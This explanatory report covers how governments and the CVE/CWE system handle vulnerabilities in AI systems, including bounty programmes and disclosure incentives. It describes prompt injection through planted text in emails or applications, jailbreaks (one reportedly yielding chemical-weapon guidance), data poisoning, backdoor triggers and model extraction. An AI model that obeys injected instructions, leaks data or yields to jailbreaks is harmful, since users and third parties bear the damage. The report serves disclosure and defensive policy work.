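# How governments can help find and fix vulnerabilities in AI systems

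## What is an AI vulnerability, and what does it take to manage one?

An AI vulnerability is a weakness in an AI system that lets someone break the rules its owner has set. A hidden sentence in a job application might make a screening tool approve the applicant, or a doctored file might take over the computer running a model. Ordinary software has such weaknesses too, and over several decades software makers, independent researchers and governments have built up a routine for dealing with them. Somebody finds a flaw and reports it privately, the maker fixes it, a public catalogue lists it, and users install the fix. Governments fund or run much of this routine. The routine only partly suits AI systems, because many of their weaknesses have no fix that users can install.

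### What counts as a vulnerability

The usual definition comes from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that helps researchers and software makers handle reports of flaws. Under the definition on the *Vulnerability* page of its disclosure guide, a system has a vulnerability if something about its condition or behaviour lets a security policy be broken, whether that policy is explicit or only implicit. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023) adopted this definition for AI.

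The definition covers violations of implicit policies. A firm that sorts job applications with a language model has probably never written down that applicants may not make the model approve them, but an applicant who does so still violates the firm's policy. The definition also doesn't require a programming mistake. Design decisions, unexpected interactions between systems and changes in the surroundings can all cause a vulnerability. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of stickers on stop signs, which were no threat to machine learning until cars began using it to steer.

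Musser and colleagues use "AI model" to mean only the set of parameters, the numbers that training produces. An AI system is the model plus everything around it, including the software that prepares its inputs, the sensors, any hand-written rules and the hardware. Their term "AI vulnerability" covers weaknesses in the mathematics of the model and weaknesses that arise where the model interacts with the other parts. The company whose customers are at risk may be unable to change the part at fault, because one company may have trained the model, another may have fine-tuned it (trained it further for a special task), and a third may have put it into a product.

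### The main kinds

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for NIST, the US standards institute, sets out the standard names for attacks on AI. In an evasion attack, someone alters an input so that a trained model misclassifies it. Image classifiers have mistaken altered stop signs for speed limit signs, and security systems have misidentified people who wore glasses. In data poisoning, an attacker controls part of the training data, and the model learns something the attacker chose. In a backdoor attack, which is a type of poisoning, the model behaves normally unless an input contains a trigger, such as a small square of white pixels in an image.

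In an extraction attack, an attacker who can query a model enough times may recover details of its design or parameters, or get it to reproduce pieces of its training data. An attacker who manages to copy the model can use the copy to help with other attacks. Musser and colleagues cite a flaw in Proofpoint's email filter that made it possible to copy the filtering model and use the copy to get spam past the original.

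Language models brought two more kinds. In prompt injection, an attacker places text where an AI system will read it, so that the system follows the attacker's instructions. The hidden sentence in the job application is an example. A jailbreak usually comes from the user, who words a request so that the model produces something its developer trained or configured it to refuse. Soon after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, users were working together on jailbreaks.

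AI tools also contain ordinary software bugs. Spring and colleagues mention a buffer overflow, a classic memory error, in Google's machine-learning library TensorFlow, and they saw no difficulty in handling it like any other bug. Some attacks combine an ordinary bug with an AI weakness. Drupal's security advisory *AI (Artificial Intelligence)* (September 2026) describes a website chatbot module that failed to filter malicious scripts out of its output. To exploit this bug, an attacker first had to plant a prompt injection in the site's editorial content.

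### From discovery to severity score

CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the handling of a flaw into discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment. The people involved are the finder, the reporter (often the same person), the vendor, the deployer who runs the product, and sometimes a coordinator who acts as an intermediary. The flaw normally receives an identifier and a severity score during this process.

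In one hypothetical but ordinary case, a software library that loads AI models from files has a bug that lets a doctored file run an attacker's commands on the machine that opens it. In another, an office assistant based on a language model reads its user's incoming email and can search the company's documents and send messages. If a stranger's email contains instructions, the assistant may follow them.

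Someone who finds the library bug can point to the faulty lines of code, but someone who finds the weakness in the assistant has only a wording that worked, perhaps not on every attempt. Lohn and Hoffman (2022), in *Securing AI*, judged exploits against machine learning to be brittle, with high failure rates, and thought them more useful as warnings than as weapons. They were writing largely about image recognition and similar systems. Since then, agents that act on what they read have given attackers more targets. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four research teams that broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026, and traced all four attacks to the same flaw.

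The finder then reports the flaw. If it is in the library, the finder writes to the maintainers, or to a coordinator such as CERT/CC if the finder can't reach them. If it is in the assistant, the report could belong with the company that sells the assistant or the company that trained its underlying model, and an outsider may not know which of them can act.

Validation means confirming that the fault is real before anyone works on it. The doctored file does the same thing to the same version of the library every time, but the assistant's replies vary from one run to the next, and its model may have changed since the report. One failed attempt to reproduce the attack on the assistant is therefore only weak evidence that the fault isn't there.

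Next come the identifier and the score, which involve four schemes with confusingly similar initials:

- CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability a unique identifier; according to IEEE, the engineering society, the MITRE Corporation runs the programme and the US cybersecurity agency CISA sponsors it.
- CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) is a catalogue of types of weakness, such as "buffer overflow", of which individual vulnerabilities are examples.
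- CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) rates how severe a vulnerability is in technical terms, on a scale up to 10.
- The NVD (National Vulnerability Database) adds severity scores and lists of affected products to CVE records, though since April 2026 NIST (2026), which runs it, has done so only for the records it gives priority.

Whether a flaw has a CVE identifier can affect whether US agencies patch it. The NVD admits only flaws that have one, and Spring and colleagues point out that when US government rules tell agencies to patch all "known" vulnerabilities, people usually take "known" to mean "in the NVD".

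The library bug gets its identifier without argument. Whether the assistant's weakness deserves one is in dispute, but prompt injection at least has its own entry among the weakness types, Common Weakness Enumeration's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*. By early December 2026, 32 CVE records cited the entry, whose number is CWE-1427. (One of them, a library-loading bug in an IBM operating system with no language model in sight, looks like a slip for CWE-427.)

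Two of those records show why a prompt injection is hard to score in the abstract. In REMS, a monitoring product from OpsTree, users could get a chat assistant to reveal its hidden instructions, a flaw that scored 5.3 (medium). In Amazon's coding service Kiro Web, crafted content could lead an agent to run an attacker's commands in a subscriber's development environment, which scored 7.5 (high) on the same version of the scale. The type of weakness is the same, and most of the gap comes from what each assistant could do. David C's essay for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, suggests a rule of thumb for assistants that can use tools, which is to assume the damage would be as bad as if the attacker could use those tools directly.

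### Remediation, mitigation and notice

Remediation removes a vulnerability by patching, retraining or withdrawing the system. Mitigation makes an attack less likely or less harmful while the vulnerability remains. The library's maintainers can remediate the flaw by rewriting the faulty lines, testing the change and releasing a new version that the doctored file does not affect.

Nobody knows how to do the equivalent for the assistant, short of switching it off. David C explains why by comparing the problem to SQL injection, an old attack in which a website visitor types a database command into a form and the database carries it out. Engineers can prevent this completely by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model, however, receives the developer's instructions and the stranger's email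 as one run of text and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all of it. Developers can reduce the risk by training the model to give priority to their instructions or by labelling the email as data. But neither measure builds a separation between instructions and data into the technology, and David C thinks there is a good chance that no full cure will ever exist.

So the assistant's vendor mitigates the risk. The most promising measure is to limit what the assistant can do when it is exposed to an attack. For example, while it reads an email from a stranger, it should have no more access than the stranger would. Ordinary code outside the model can enforce this limit no matter how persuasive the email is. Marking outside content makes an attack harder, and logs of failed actions can reveal an attacker who is still refining one. Filters that look for known phrases help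 less because an attacker can always rephrase. If the remaining risk is still too high, David C advises that a language model may be the wrong tool for the job.

Vendors do announce fixes for this kind of flaw. In August 2026, Atlassian, a maker of workplace software, fixed one that let a single crafted link make its Rovo assistant leak company data (Mascellino, 2026, *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*). Amazon fixed the one in Kiro Web. According to the vulnerability's record, the fault lay partly in how the product cleaned up content, which is ordinary code that Amazon could change. Musser and colleagues had expected that patching may be fairly simple when a vulnerability arises from how a system is put together, even if the model itself can't be repaired. Such a fix closes one route to the harm, but the model remains as likely as before to follow instructions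 in whatever it reads.

The last step is to notify users. The advisory for the library lists the affected versions, and deployers check what they have installed and update it. When the vendor hosts the product, users may have nothing to do; the Kiro Web record reads, "No customer action is required." If the vendor has only mitigated a weakness, the notice must also cover what risk remains and which of the assistant's powers users might want to turn off. For this reason, Lohn and Hoffman argued that disclosure should be aimed at users and their security teams as well as vendors, although a warning about a flaw that nobody can patch also reaches attackers.

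### How AI vulnerabilities differ from ordinary flaws

Musser and colleagues list four differences between AI vulnerabilities and ordinary bugs, including the difficulty of patching seen with the assistant. Another is that many AI vulnerabilities arise from the interaction between training data and the training algorithm, rather than from code that a programmer wrote. Developers therefore often cannot predict them before the model is fully trained, and afterwards they cannot test every input that a user might supply.

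Repair may be expensive or impossible. Retraining a model can cost a lot, make it worse at its normal work, and introduce new weaknesses. Lohn and Hoffman describe a competition to protect image classifiers against subtle noise patterns. The winning entry trained on more than a billion images and its accuracy fell from 79 to 62 percent, yet attacks of the same type still succeeded more than half the time. Lohn and Hoffman also report that OpenAI noticed a bug in its GPT-3 model but did not retrain it, because the bug was not critical enough to justify the estimated $4.6 million cost. Both cases predate today's models, so their figures should not be applied to current ones. The examples illustrate a trade-off that David C also describes for prompt injection, in which an organisation may knowingly keep a vulnerable system running because the alternatives cost more.

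AI vulnerabilities can also be short-lived or confined to one setting. Some organisations continually retrain their models on new data, and others run many locally adapted copies of one central model. An attack or defence that works on one copy may fail on another. In an example from Lohn and Hoffman, a phone that adapts its face recognition to its owner might accept a deceptive image that every other phone rejects. Ordinary vulnerability management often uses a version number to determine whether a system is affected, but this is less reliable when models vary in these ways. The Kiro Web record gives a version range but also has to list the models with which the flaw appeared, including DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3-coder-next.

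It is also unclear what counts as a vulnerability. Someone who wears sunglasses to make face recognition harder has altered the input to an AI system and degraded its performance. This is close to the textbook description of evasion, but few people would call it an attack. Musser and colleagues concede that ordinary software has unclear cases too.

They also concede that system administrators often leave ordinary software unpatched because patching is difficult or slow. The differences are therefore largely ones of degree, and the experts whose views Musser and colleagues report did not think they justified a separate set of processes for AI. The difficulty of repair probably disrupts the existing routine most of the four differences, because much of that routine depends on a patch arriving.

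### Flaws that AI finds in other software

An AI-found flaw is a weakness that an AI model discovers in any kind of software. If a model finds a memory error in a web browser, the browser has an ordinary vulnerability and no AI system is at risk. A way to inject instructions into an email assistant is an AI vulnerability, even if a person found it without using AI. The two categories overlap only in cases such as a model finding a bug in a machine-learning library. They also call for different remedies. Most AI-found flaws can be patched in the usual way, but they are difficult to manage because so many arrive so quickly.

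Reports of both kinds still go to the same vendor inboxes, coordinators and databases, and a CVE identifier attaches to a product regardless of what the product does or who or what found the flaw. In *Managing the Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Artificial Intelligence*, Dempsey (2021) argues that existing disclosure policies should be assumed to cover AI vulnerabilities, because AI models are software and their weaknesses are in key respects a subset of cyber vulnerabilities. He adds that these policies should mention AI by name, at least for a while, because many people will otherwise not realise that it is included.

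Because both kinds share a route, a surge in one can delay the other. A report about an office assistant, for example, may have to wait behind many reports about browsers. When government bodies issued new advice on disclosure programmes, CPO Magazine noted that organisations were preparing for attackers to find flaws at "machine speed" and were considering major changes to how they report and repair flaws.

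### The 2022 workshop on government support

In July 2022 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University and a Stanford University programme on technology and governance held a workshop for specialists from industry, academia, law and government. Participants discussed how far standard cybersecurity processes could handle AI vulnerabilities, what kept people from sharing information about them, how the law applied, and where government support could help. The resulting report by Musser and colleagues, published in April 2023, describes what most participants agreed on, though not every author endorsed every item. The workshop took place four months before the release of ChatGPT, when most known attacks on AI had happened in research settings, and participants were wary of sweeping new laws.

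The report's 11 recommendations fall into four groups. To extend ordinary cybersecurity to AI, it recommends that organisations manage security risks throughout an AI system's life, try out existing processes such as CVE on AI flaws, and learn from researchers who study bias and robustness. To improve information sharing and security culture, it recommends that companies deploying AI exchange warnings, make security part of development from the start, and be open about high-risk systems. On the law, it recommends that US agencies clarify how their cybersecurity powers apply to AI, and it advises against amending the anti-hacking laws for now. For research, it recommends closer work between machine-learning and security specialists, more public money for AI security (including open-source defensive tools), and government test beds or audits that go beyond writing standards.

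## Why not leave the problem to the companies that build AI?

AI companies know their own systems best, their customers can leave, and several of them pay outsiders to report flaws. Anyone who wants governments to help has to show where this falls short. Musser and colleagues wrote only that security is an area where industry "may underinvest", and put most of their reasons in endnotes. Four arguments address whether companies do enough on their own, and some have better evidence than others.

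### Harm that falls on other people

A company that sells a flawed system rarely pays for all the damage. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fix would cost a developer $1 million. It would save the developer $0.4 million in refunds and lost business, and save everyone else $2 million. The fix is worth making because it would prevent $2.4 million of harm, but the developer will not make it because it would lose $0.6 million by doing so. Economists call the $2 million of harm to others an externality, a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision.

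On these figures, the developer would gain from making the fix if a little more than $0.6 million of the outside benefit went to the company. A subsidy or a liability rule could bring that about, and so could customers. If the $2 million falls on paying customers who understand the risk, they can demand the fix or a lower price. The argument for government action is stronger when the victims have no dealings with the developer, such as people harmed by a crime planned with the help of a jailbroken model.

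Customers also can't punish companies for risks they don't see. Dempsey and Grotto's *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems* says that too many organisations adopting machine learning "are oblivious to their vulnerabilities". A buyer who can't tell a secure model from an insecure one has little reason to pay more for the secure one.

### Records that everyone can use

Somebody has to check each reported flaw, work out which versions it affects and keep the public record of it up to date. Every company can use that record, including those that paid nothing towards it, so each would rather another did the work. Economists call such records public goods, and markets tend to supply too few of them.

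In a case from 2026, for example, the security researcher Aonan Guan used prompt injection to hijack AI agents from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft that worked with the code-hosting service GitHub, and stole access keys or tokens each time. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, Anthropic paid him $100, Microsoft's GitHub paid $500 and Google paid an undisclosed sum. None of them published an advisory or assigned a CVE identifier, so people running older versions had no warning.

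Vendors will publish some records of flaws without any help from government. When researchers presented critical flaws in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in August 2026, all three companies released mitigations and Anthropic assigned a CVE identifier, as eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* reported. But defenders need a complete list, and each vendor decides for itself which flaws to disclose.

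### Reasons not to look

Several participants in the 2022 workshop thought that flaws in AI attract more attention than ordinary bugs, which gives companies a strong incentive not to disclose them. Musser and colleagues add that organisations may prefer not to learn about such flaws, and may spend too little on looking for them. A company that finds a flaw must either pay to deal with it or knowingly leave it in place.

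Legal risk may add to this reluctance. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites legal scholars who warned that a written record of a risk could later help plaintiffs prove negligence. It also reports that in October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) about a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many kinds of harmful request. The email included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, but Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

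One unanswered email is weak evidence of a company's motives. Barton-Cooper and Gleave acknowledge that an understaffed safety team would also explain the lack of a reply. They also have an interest in the matter, as researchers who want better treatment from the companies.

Governments can make this problem worse. Musser and colleagues note that the incentive to stay ignorant of flaws isn't unique to AI, that norms against staying ignorant have gradually developed for other software, and that bad policy can bring the incentive back. For instance, a rule against releasing software with known flaws gives a company a reason not to look for them.

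### Flaws with no single owner

The CVE programme generally lets a product's owner decide what counts as a vulnerability in it. Musser and colleagues point out that this rule is hard to apply when different organisations own different parts of an AI system.

The problem is harder when one attack works on models from several vendors. Each vendor can protect its own model, but none is responsible for warning the others. In one case, researchers told several companies that a single invisible change to a text's encoding could disrupt their commercial language systems. The researchers got little response, and most of the companies had not fixed the flaw at the time.

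Contracts can also restrict what researchers share about vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which pays for jailbreaks that extract information about biological threats, requires a non-disclosure agreement. Participants may not reveal any jailbreak outside the programme without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has fixed it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it is unclear whether a researcher bound by such terms may warn another vendor whose model has the same weakness.

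Companies wrote these terms and could change them. Anthropic's newer channel for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks in its Claude Fable 5 model requires no such agreement and expressly lets researchers report the same jailbreak to other vendors, but it offers no payment.

### What vendors' disclosure policies cover

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, USENIX Security Symposium 2026) provides the broadest evidence on what companies do unprompted. The researchers took 264 AI vendors from product lists kept by the research firm Gartner and looked for each vendor's disclosure policy on bounty platforms, through web searches and on the vendor's own site. They categorized the passages about AI, used archived pages to trace how the policies had changed, and compared the results with 320 AI incidents and 260 academic papers.

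*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, a 2025 preprint, reports that 36% of the vendors had no established policy and only 18% mentioned AI risks. About 40% ran bounty programmes, and another 16% accepted vulnerability reports without paying for them. Only 8% of the companies that supply generative models lacked a channel for reports, compared with 68% of those that sell data-science and machine-learning platforms.

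These headline figures are the same in the preprint and the USENIX version. The main difference is in how Piao and colleagues describe the comparison with incidents and research. In the preprint's abstract, they gave the size of the full collections, 1,130 incidents and 359 papers, from which they had selected the 320 and 260. They also wrote in that abstract that policies had "lagged behind" both research and real events. In the USENIX version, they suggested only that vendors "may" respond later.

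The policies that discuss AI accept some kinds of flaw far more readily than others. Piao and colleagues counted how often vendors put each kind in or out of scope:

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
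| Hallucination (false statements by a model) | 1 | 6 |

The counts are small, but they fit the argument about outside harm. Vendors nearly always want reports of model extraction, which threatens their own property. They usually refuse reports of jailbreaks, although the worst harm from a jailbreak may fall on people who are neither the vendor nor its customers. Google's explanation was that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, which leaves out anyone the user goes on to hurt.

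There are other possible explanations for these exclusions. Vendors most often said they excluded a flaw because it had no demonstrable impact, was expected behaviour, or couldn't be reproduced consistently. OpenAI argued that problems in a model are not separate flaws that it can fix directly. Jailbreaks are both harder to fix than a leak of customer data and more harmful to outsiders, so the study can't show which difference explains their exclusion.

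Vendors began changing their policies quickly only after ChatGPT appeared. Piao and colleagues found 205 AI-related changes by 46 vendors between 2018 and August 2025. The earliest was in December 2018, when the travel site Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bug bounty. They date the next, Asana's decision to accept reports of prompt injection, to 2020, which looks too early because the term came into use only in 2022. Seven companies changed their policies in 2023 and at least twenty in 2024. Researchers published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor in the sample expressly accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023.

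The policies also often don't cover the harms that people report. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of the incidents and misinformation 15%, but few policies invite reports of either. The incident database relies heavily on the press, so it probably overstates how common newsworthy failures are and misses flaws that companies fixed quietly. Many of these incidents also involved no attacker, so a security bounty may be the wrong place to report them.

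Companies also don't always act as their written policies suggest. The coding tool Cursor had a policy that didn't mention AI, but its developers patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code. The study measures what companies invite people to report and has no data on how many flaws they fixed.

### What company bounties pay for

Bounties have grown since then. Google paid over $17 million to more than 700 researchers in 2025, over 40% more than the year before, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. It also opened a dedicated programme for AI. heise online's *Google* put the company's payments for AI vulnerabilities that year at $890,000, or about 5% of the total. (It credits $390,000 of this to the new programme, while TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* gives $350,000.)

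In March 2026, OpenAI opened a public bounty for safety problems that don't qualify as security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). It accepts prompt injections that hijack a user's agent if the attack works at least half the time. This threshold is a practical way to validate flaws that show up only on some attempts. The public bounty excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI runs private campaigns for those that involve particular harms. It made its biology campaign permanent in July and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Participants must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's reward for a universal jailbreak has risen from $25,000 in an earlier programme to as much as $35,000.

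OpenAI's largest reward is for conventional security work. It pays up to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). Of the programmes Piao and colleagues examined, 33 had public prices for AI flaws. Twenty of these used the same scale for AI and ordinary flaws, nine generally paid more for AI flaws, and four paid less. None paid more for an AI flaw than for the most severe ordinary one. A bounty reflects what a report is worth to the company and how hard the flaw is to find, so it may not match the harm to everyone else.

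Barton-Cooper and Gleave found in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* had earlier described plans to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks. Researchers outside the private programmes can only find a personal contact or publish, and some also worry about legal threats.

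AI-generated reports are straining bounty programmes for ordinary software. Google froze its bounty for open-source software because of a flood of poorly researched reports, according to Garland (2026), in *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*. GitHub split its programme into public and private parts for a similar reason, according to Hale (2026), in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*. TechSpot reported that Apple set quotas, which at first blocked a seven-person team that had used ChatGPT to find more than 50 exploits in three weeks. Although these cases involve flaws found by AI rather than flaws in AI systems, they show that a company can narrow or close its bounty when reading reports takes more work, even if some of the reports are good.

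### The case for leaving it to companies

Sceptics of government action have a good deal of evidence from the past three years. The companies with the most at stake have made the most progress without a law requiring it. Most model suppliers have a reporting channel, rewards are rising, and Anthropic reversed some of its restrictive terms in its newer programme. If the trend continues, companies might fix today's gaps before a public scheme designed around them is ready.

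Public money can also replace private money. If the fix in the invented example would save the developer $1.2 million instead of $0.4 million, the developer would pay for it anyway, and a government grant would only add to its profits. An official outside the company would struggle to tell the two cases apart, and the developer would have an incentive to claim it couldn't afford the fix. Musser and colleagues therefore advised governments to fund security research that complements what industry already has an incentive to do.

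Agencies may be slower and less expert than the companies they are trying to help. A 2019 executive order required US agencies to document what authority they might have over AI. Many declined to respond or gave what Musser and colleagues call "extremely surface-level responses". An agency would also have to compete with AI companies to hire staff who could judge whether a jailbreak gives an attacker real help.

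Outside pressure has sometimes prompted companies to act. In 2026 the US government cut off access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch, reportedly over a jailbreak that unlocked its cyberattack abilities. After the government lifted its export controls, Anthropic said the industry had no consistent way to evaluate jailbreaks (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic then opened its channel for cybersecurity jailbreaks and published a draft severity scale it had worked on with industry partners. The scale runs from 0 to 4 and takes account of how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find.

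This episode supports arguments both for and against leaving the problem to companies. Companies designed the scale and the reporting channel, probably faster than an agency could have, but they did so after a government intervened. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also note that Anthropic's programme for biological jailbreaks, where the possible harm is at least as grave, kept its restrictive terms. They think the strength of outside pressure explains the difference better than the severity of the risk does.

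### A test for government measures

A government measure should therefore do something that companies would not do, or would do too late. A public bounty for model extraction would probably fail this test today, because companies already want those reports. A public route for reporting jailbreaks would pass where companies refuse such reports, and so would a complete record of flaws that companies prefer to settle privately. The result can change as companies alter their programmes, so officials need to apply the test again when they renew a measure.

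## Can the existing vulnerability databases record flaws in AI systems?

The CVE programme already lists many flaws in AI products, and under its rules nobody may reject a flaw merely because it involves AI. But every CVE record has to name an affected product, and the company that owns the product usually gets to decide first whether it has a flaw. This system works well for flaws in the software around a model but mostly doesn't cover weaknesses in the model itself, such as jailbreaks. The other public records of AI failures cover those weaknesses only in part.

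### How a flaw gets a CVE identifier

The programme works through numbering authorities, organisations that may assign identifiers within an agreed scope. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported more than 530 of them. Many are software makers that cover only their own products. Others are security researchers, companies that run bug bounties, or national response teams. Organisations called Roots oversee them, and authorities of last resort, such as MITRE, handle flaws that no other authority covers.

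Version 4.2.0 of the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which took effect in August, requires anyone who wants an identifier to first ask the authority with the most appropriate scope, usually the product's owner. If the flaw is already public and the owner declines or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a Root must decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability and, if so, get another authority to assign the identifier. If the flaw is still secret and the owner denies that it is a vulnerability, the requester must start a formal dispute.

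To count as a vulnerability, a weakness must be exploitable and harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also includes CERT/CC's wording about violating an explicit or implicit security policy. An authority should assign an identifier whether or not a fix exists, so a flaw in an AI model can receive one even if it is difficult to repair. If the authority still can't decide after a good-faith effort, it should assign one anyway.

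If a supplier decides that its product has a vulnerability, other numbering authorities should agree, but there is no matching rule for a supplier's denial. In January 2026 the CVE Board (2026), which governs the programme, discussed a case in which a supplier did not consider a reported issue a vulnerability. A second numbering authority took up the dispute for the researcher and eventually published the record itself. Nothing in the Board's account suggests that the case involved AI. Some suppliers also set a "bug bar" and assign identifiers only to flaws above a certain level of risk. MITRE can override such a supplier after a valid dispute, but only if somebody knows about the flaw and is willing to dispute the decision.

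Two owners can therefore treat similar flaws differently. OpenAI (2025), a numbering authority for its own products, generally assigns identifiers for flaws in software it distributes but not for flaws on its own servers. Amazon assigned one to the Kiro Web flaw even though it hosts the product. OpenAI's approach makes some sense where users can't act on the information. But the rules also call for an identifier when a flaw could cause significant harm, and they don't allow an authority to refuse one solely because a product runs in the cloud.

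Version 4.2.0 added a rule that matters for bounty programmes with non-disclosure agreements. An authority must now offer a way to request an identifier without terms that hinder assigning it and publishing the record. Otherwise, it loses its right of first refusal, and the researcher can request the identifier elsewhere.

### The rules applied to four cases

The rules prohibit using the type of technology as the sole reason for a decision. They contain nothing else specific to AI, so applying them to AI flaws takes some interpretation.

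The bug in a library that loads models easily qualifies for an identifier because its security impact is obvious. The doctored file doesn't get its own identifier because the rules exclude general-purpose malicious code. Products that contain the same faulty code share one identifier.

An office assistant that leaks its user's documents after reading a hostile email also qualifies, because the leak breaches confidentiality. How many identifiers to assign is less obvious. When a product is vulnerable because it uses another product's functions, the rules give each vulnerable product its own identifier if there is a secure way to use those functions, and all of them one shared identifier if there isn't. David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have a full cure, which, taken literally, could support a single identifier for all assistants built on the same model. In practice, numbering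 authorities have issued separate ones, as they did for REMS and Kiro Web. That fits the view that developers can make an assistant reasonably safe by limiting what it can do. The rules also favour separate identifiers when it is uncertain whether a secure way exists.

A jailbreak that works on several companies' models usually doesn't qualify for an entry in these databases. Under the closest rule, ways around "inherently imperfect detection or exploit mitigation techniques" normally don't count as vulnerabilities. A model's trained refusals and the filters around it fit that description fairly well. A jailbreak that only gives a user dangerous instructions also doesn't clearly breach confidentiality, integrity or availability.

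A jailbreak could arguably still qualify for an identifier. A developer's ban on weapons advice might count as a security policy, and a universal jailbreak might show that the model's protections are fundamentally ineffective, which the rule treats as an exception. But the developer would normally decide first, and OpenAI's policy already excludes jailbreaks. Even if a request succeeded, no single entry would cover the attack, because models from different companies presumably don't share the vulnerable code and each would get its own identifier. The outcome changes if the jailbreak makes an agent run commands or reveal someone else's data, because the application then has an ordinary security flaw.

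Some poisoned datasets could qualify for an identifier. Numbering authorities "may" treat a product as vulnerable if somebody has modified it to make it malicious. A tampered copy of a popular public dataset could therefore qualify if the authority accepts that a dataset is a product. A published model trained on that copy could also qualify. The rules advise against identifiers for products that were never publicly available, such as a company's private training data.

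NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* generally opposes CVE identifiers for models but accepts deliberate poisoning as a possible exception. A poisoned set of weights is a distinct object that people can track, although NVIDIA thinks checking where data came from is often the better remedy. *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026), from the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes backdoored models and poisoned datasets as outside the CVE programme's scope. That may be true of past practice, but the programme's rules have allowed an identifier for a product turned malicious since at least 2024.

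### What the CVE AI Working Group has settled

The programme set up an AI Working Group in August 2024 to work out which AI flaws should get identifiers, according to Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem*. That December a member of the CVE Board (2024) warned that without clear guidelines, outside organisations might decide the matter for the programme, with inconsistent results. The group then surveyed its members, specialists who had volunteered to work on the question, about whether specific cases deserved identifiers. In January 2025 it told the CVE Board (2025) that the results were "surprisingly mixed".

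By October 2025 the group had a draft playbook for organisations that release products containing AI. It concentrated on prompt injection and model-loading bugs, the two easiest of the four cases. The group told the CVE Board that most issues arise in applications of AI models, not in the models themselves. This view has a practical basis, since a developer can restrict an assistant's access even when nobody can repair the underlying model. But it helps little with jailbreaks, where the application may be working as its developer built it.

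Board members asked for more precise guidance on the difference between a vulnerability, a weakness and an exploit, and discussed whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post. They also broadly supported putting worked case studies on the CVE website. The playbook doesn't appear to have become binding. The revised rules of August 2026 don't mention it, and none of the listed changes is specific to AI. In May 2025 the group also told the CVE Board that it planned to work with colleagues on tags to mark AI-related records. The 2026 rules list tags for hosted services, disputed records and unsupported products, but none for AI.

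The programme's attention has since moved towards flaws found by AI. More than 700 people from 70 countries registered for its July forum on AI, but the forum was about the many flaws that AI finds in ordinary software, not flaws in AI systems (CVE Program, 2026). CISA also wants AI companies to play a larger part in the programme (*AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*, Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). If more of them became numbering authorities, the programme would assign CVE identifiers faster, but more developers would also make the first decision on flaws in their own models.

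The catalogue of weakness types, Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), has made more definite progress. In June 2024, Max Rattray of the security firm Praetorian submitted what became its entry for prompt injection, CWE-1427, and a separate AI working group for the catalogue gave feedback on it. CWE classes prompt injection as a kind of command injection and recommends reviewing a product's design as well as attacking it with known prompts. The entry gives vendors a shared name for the problem but doesn't determine whether a given case deserves a CVE identifier.

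### How many AI entries the CVE list holds

In September 2022, Musser and colleagues knew of only one CVE entry about a vulnerability in a machine-learning model, the entry for Proofpoint's copied spam filter. The number now depends almost entirely on which kinds of entries one includes.

The broadest count is in *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, by the security company TrendAI, which examined 330,239 CVE records and found 6,086 from 2018 to 2025 that directly affected AI systems, or just under 2%. Of these, 2,130 dated from 2025, 34.6% more than the year before, which implies about 1,580 for 2024. Yet Fluency Security's *State of AI Vulnerability 2025* looked at two years of published CVE data and concluded that the number of AI-specific vulnerabilities was still relatively small. It criticised another company, Wallarm, for reporting more than 400 in 2024 by including almost any flaw connected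 with an application programming interface (API), the channel through which programs exchange requests.

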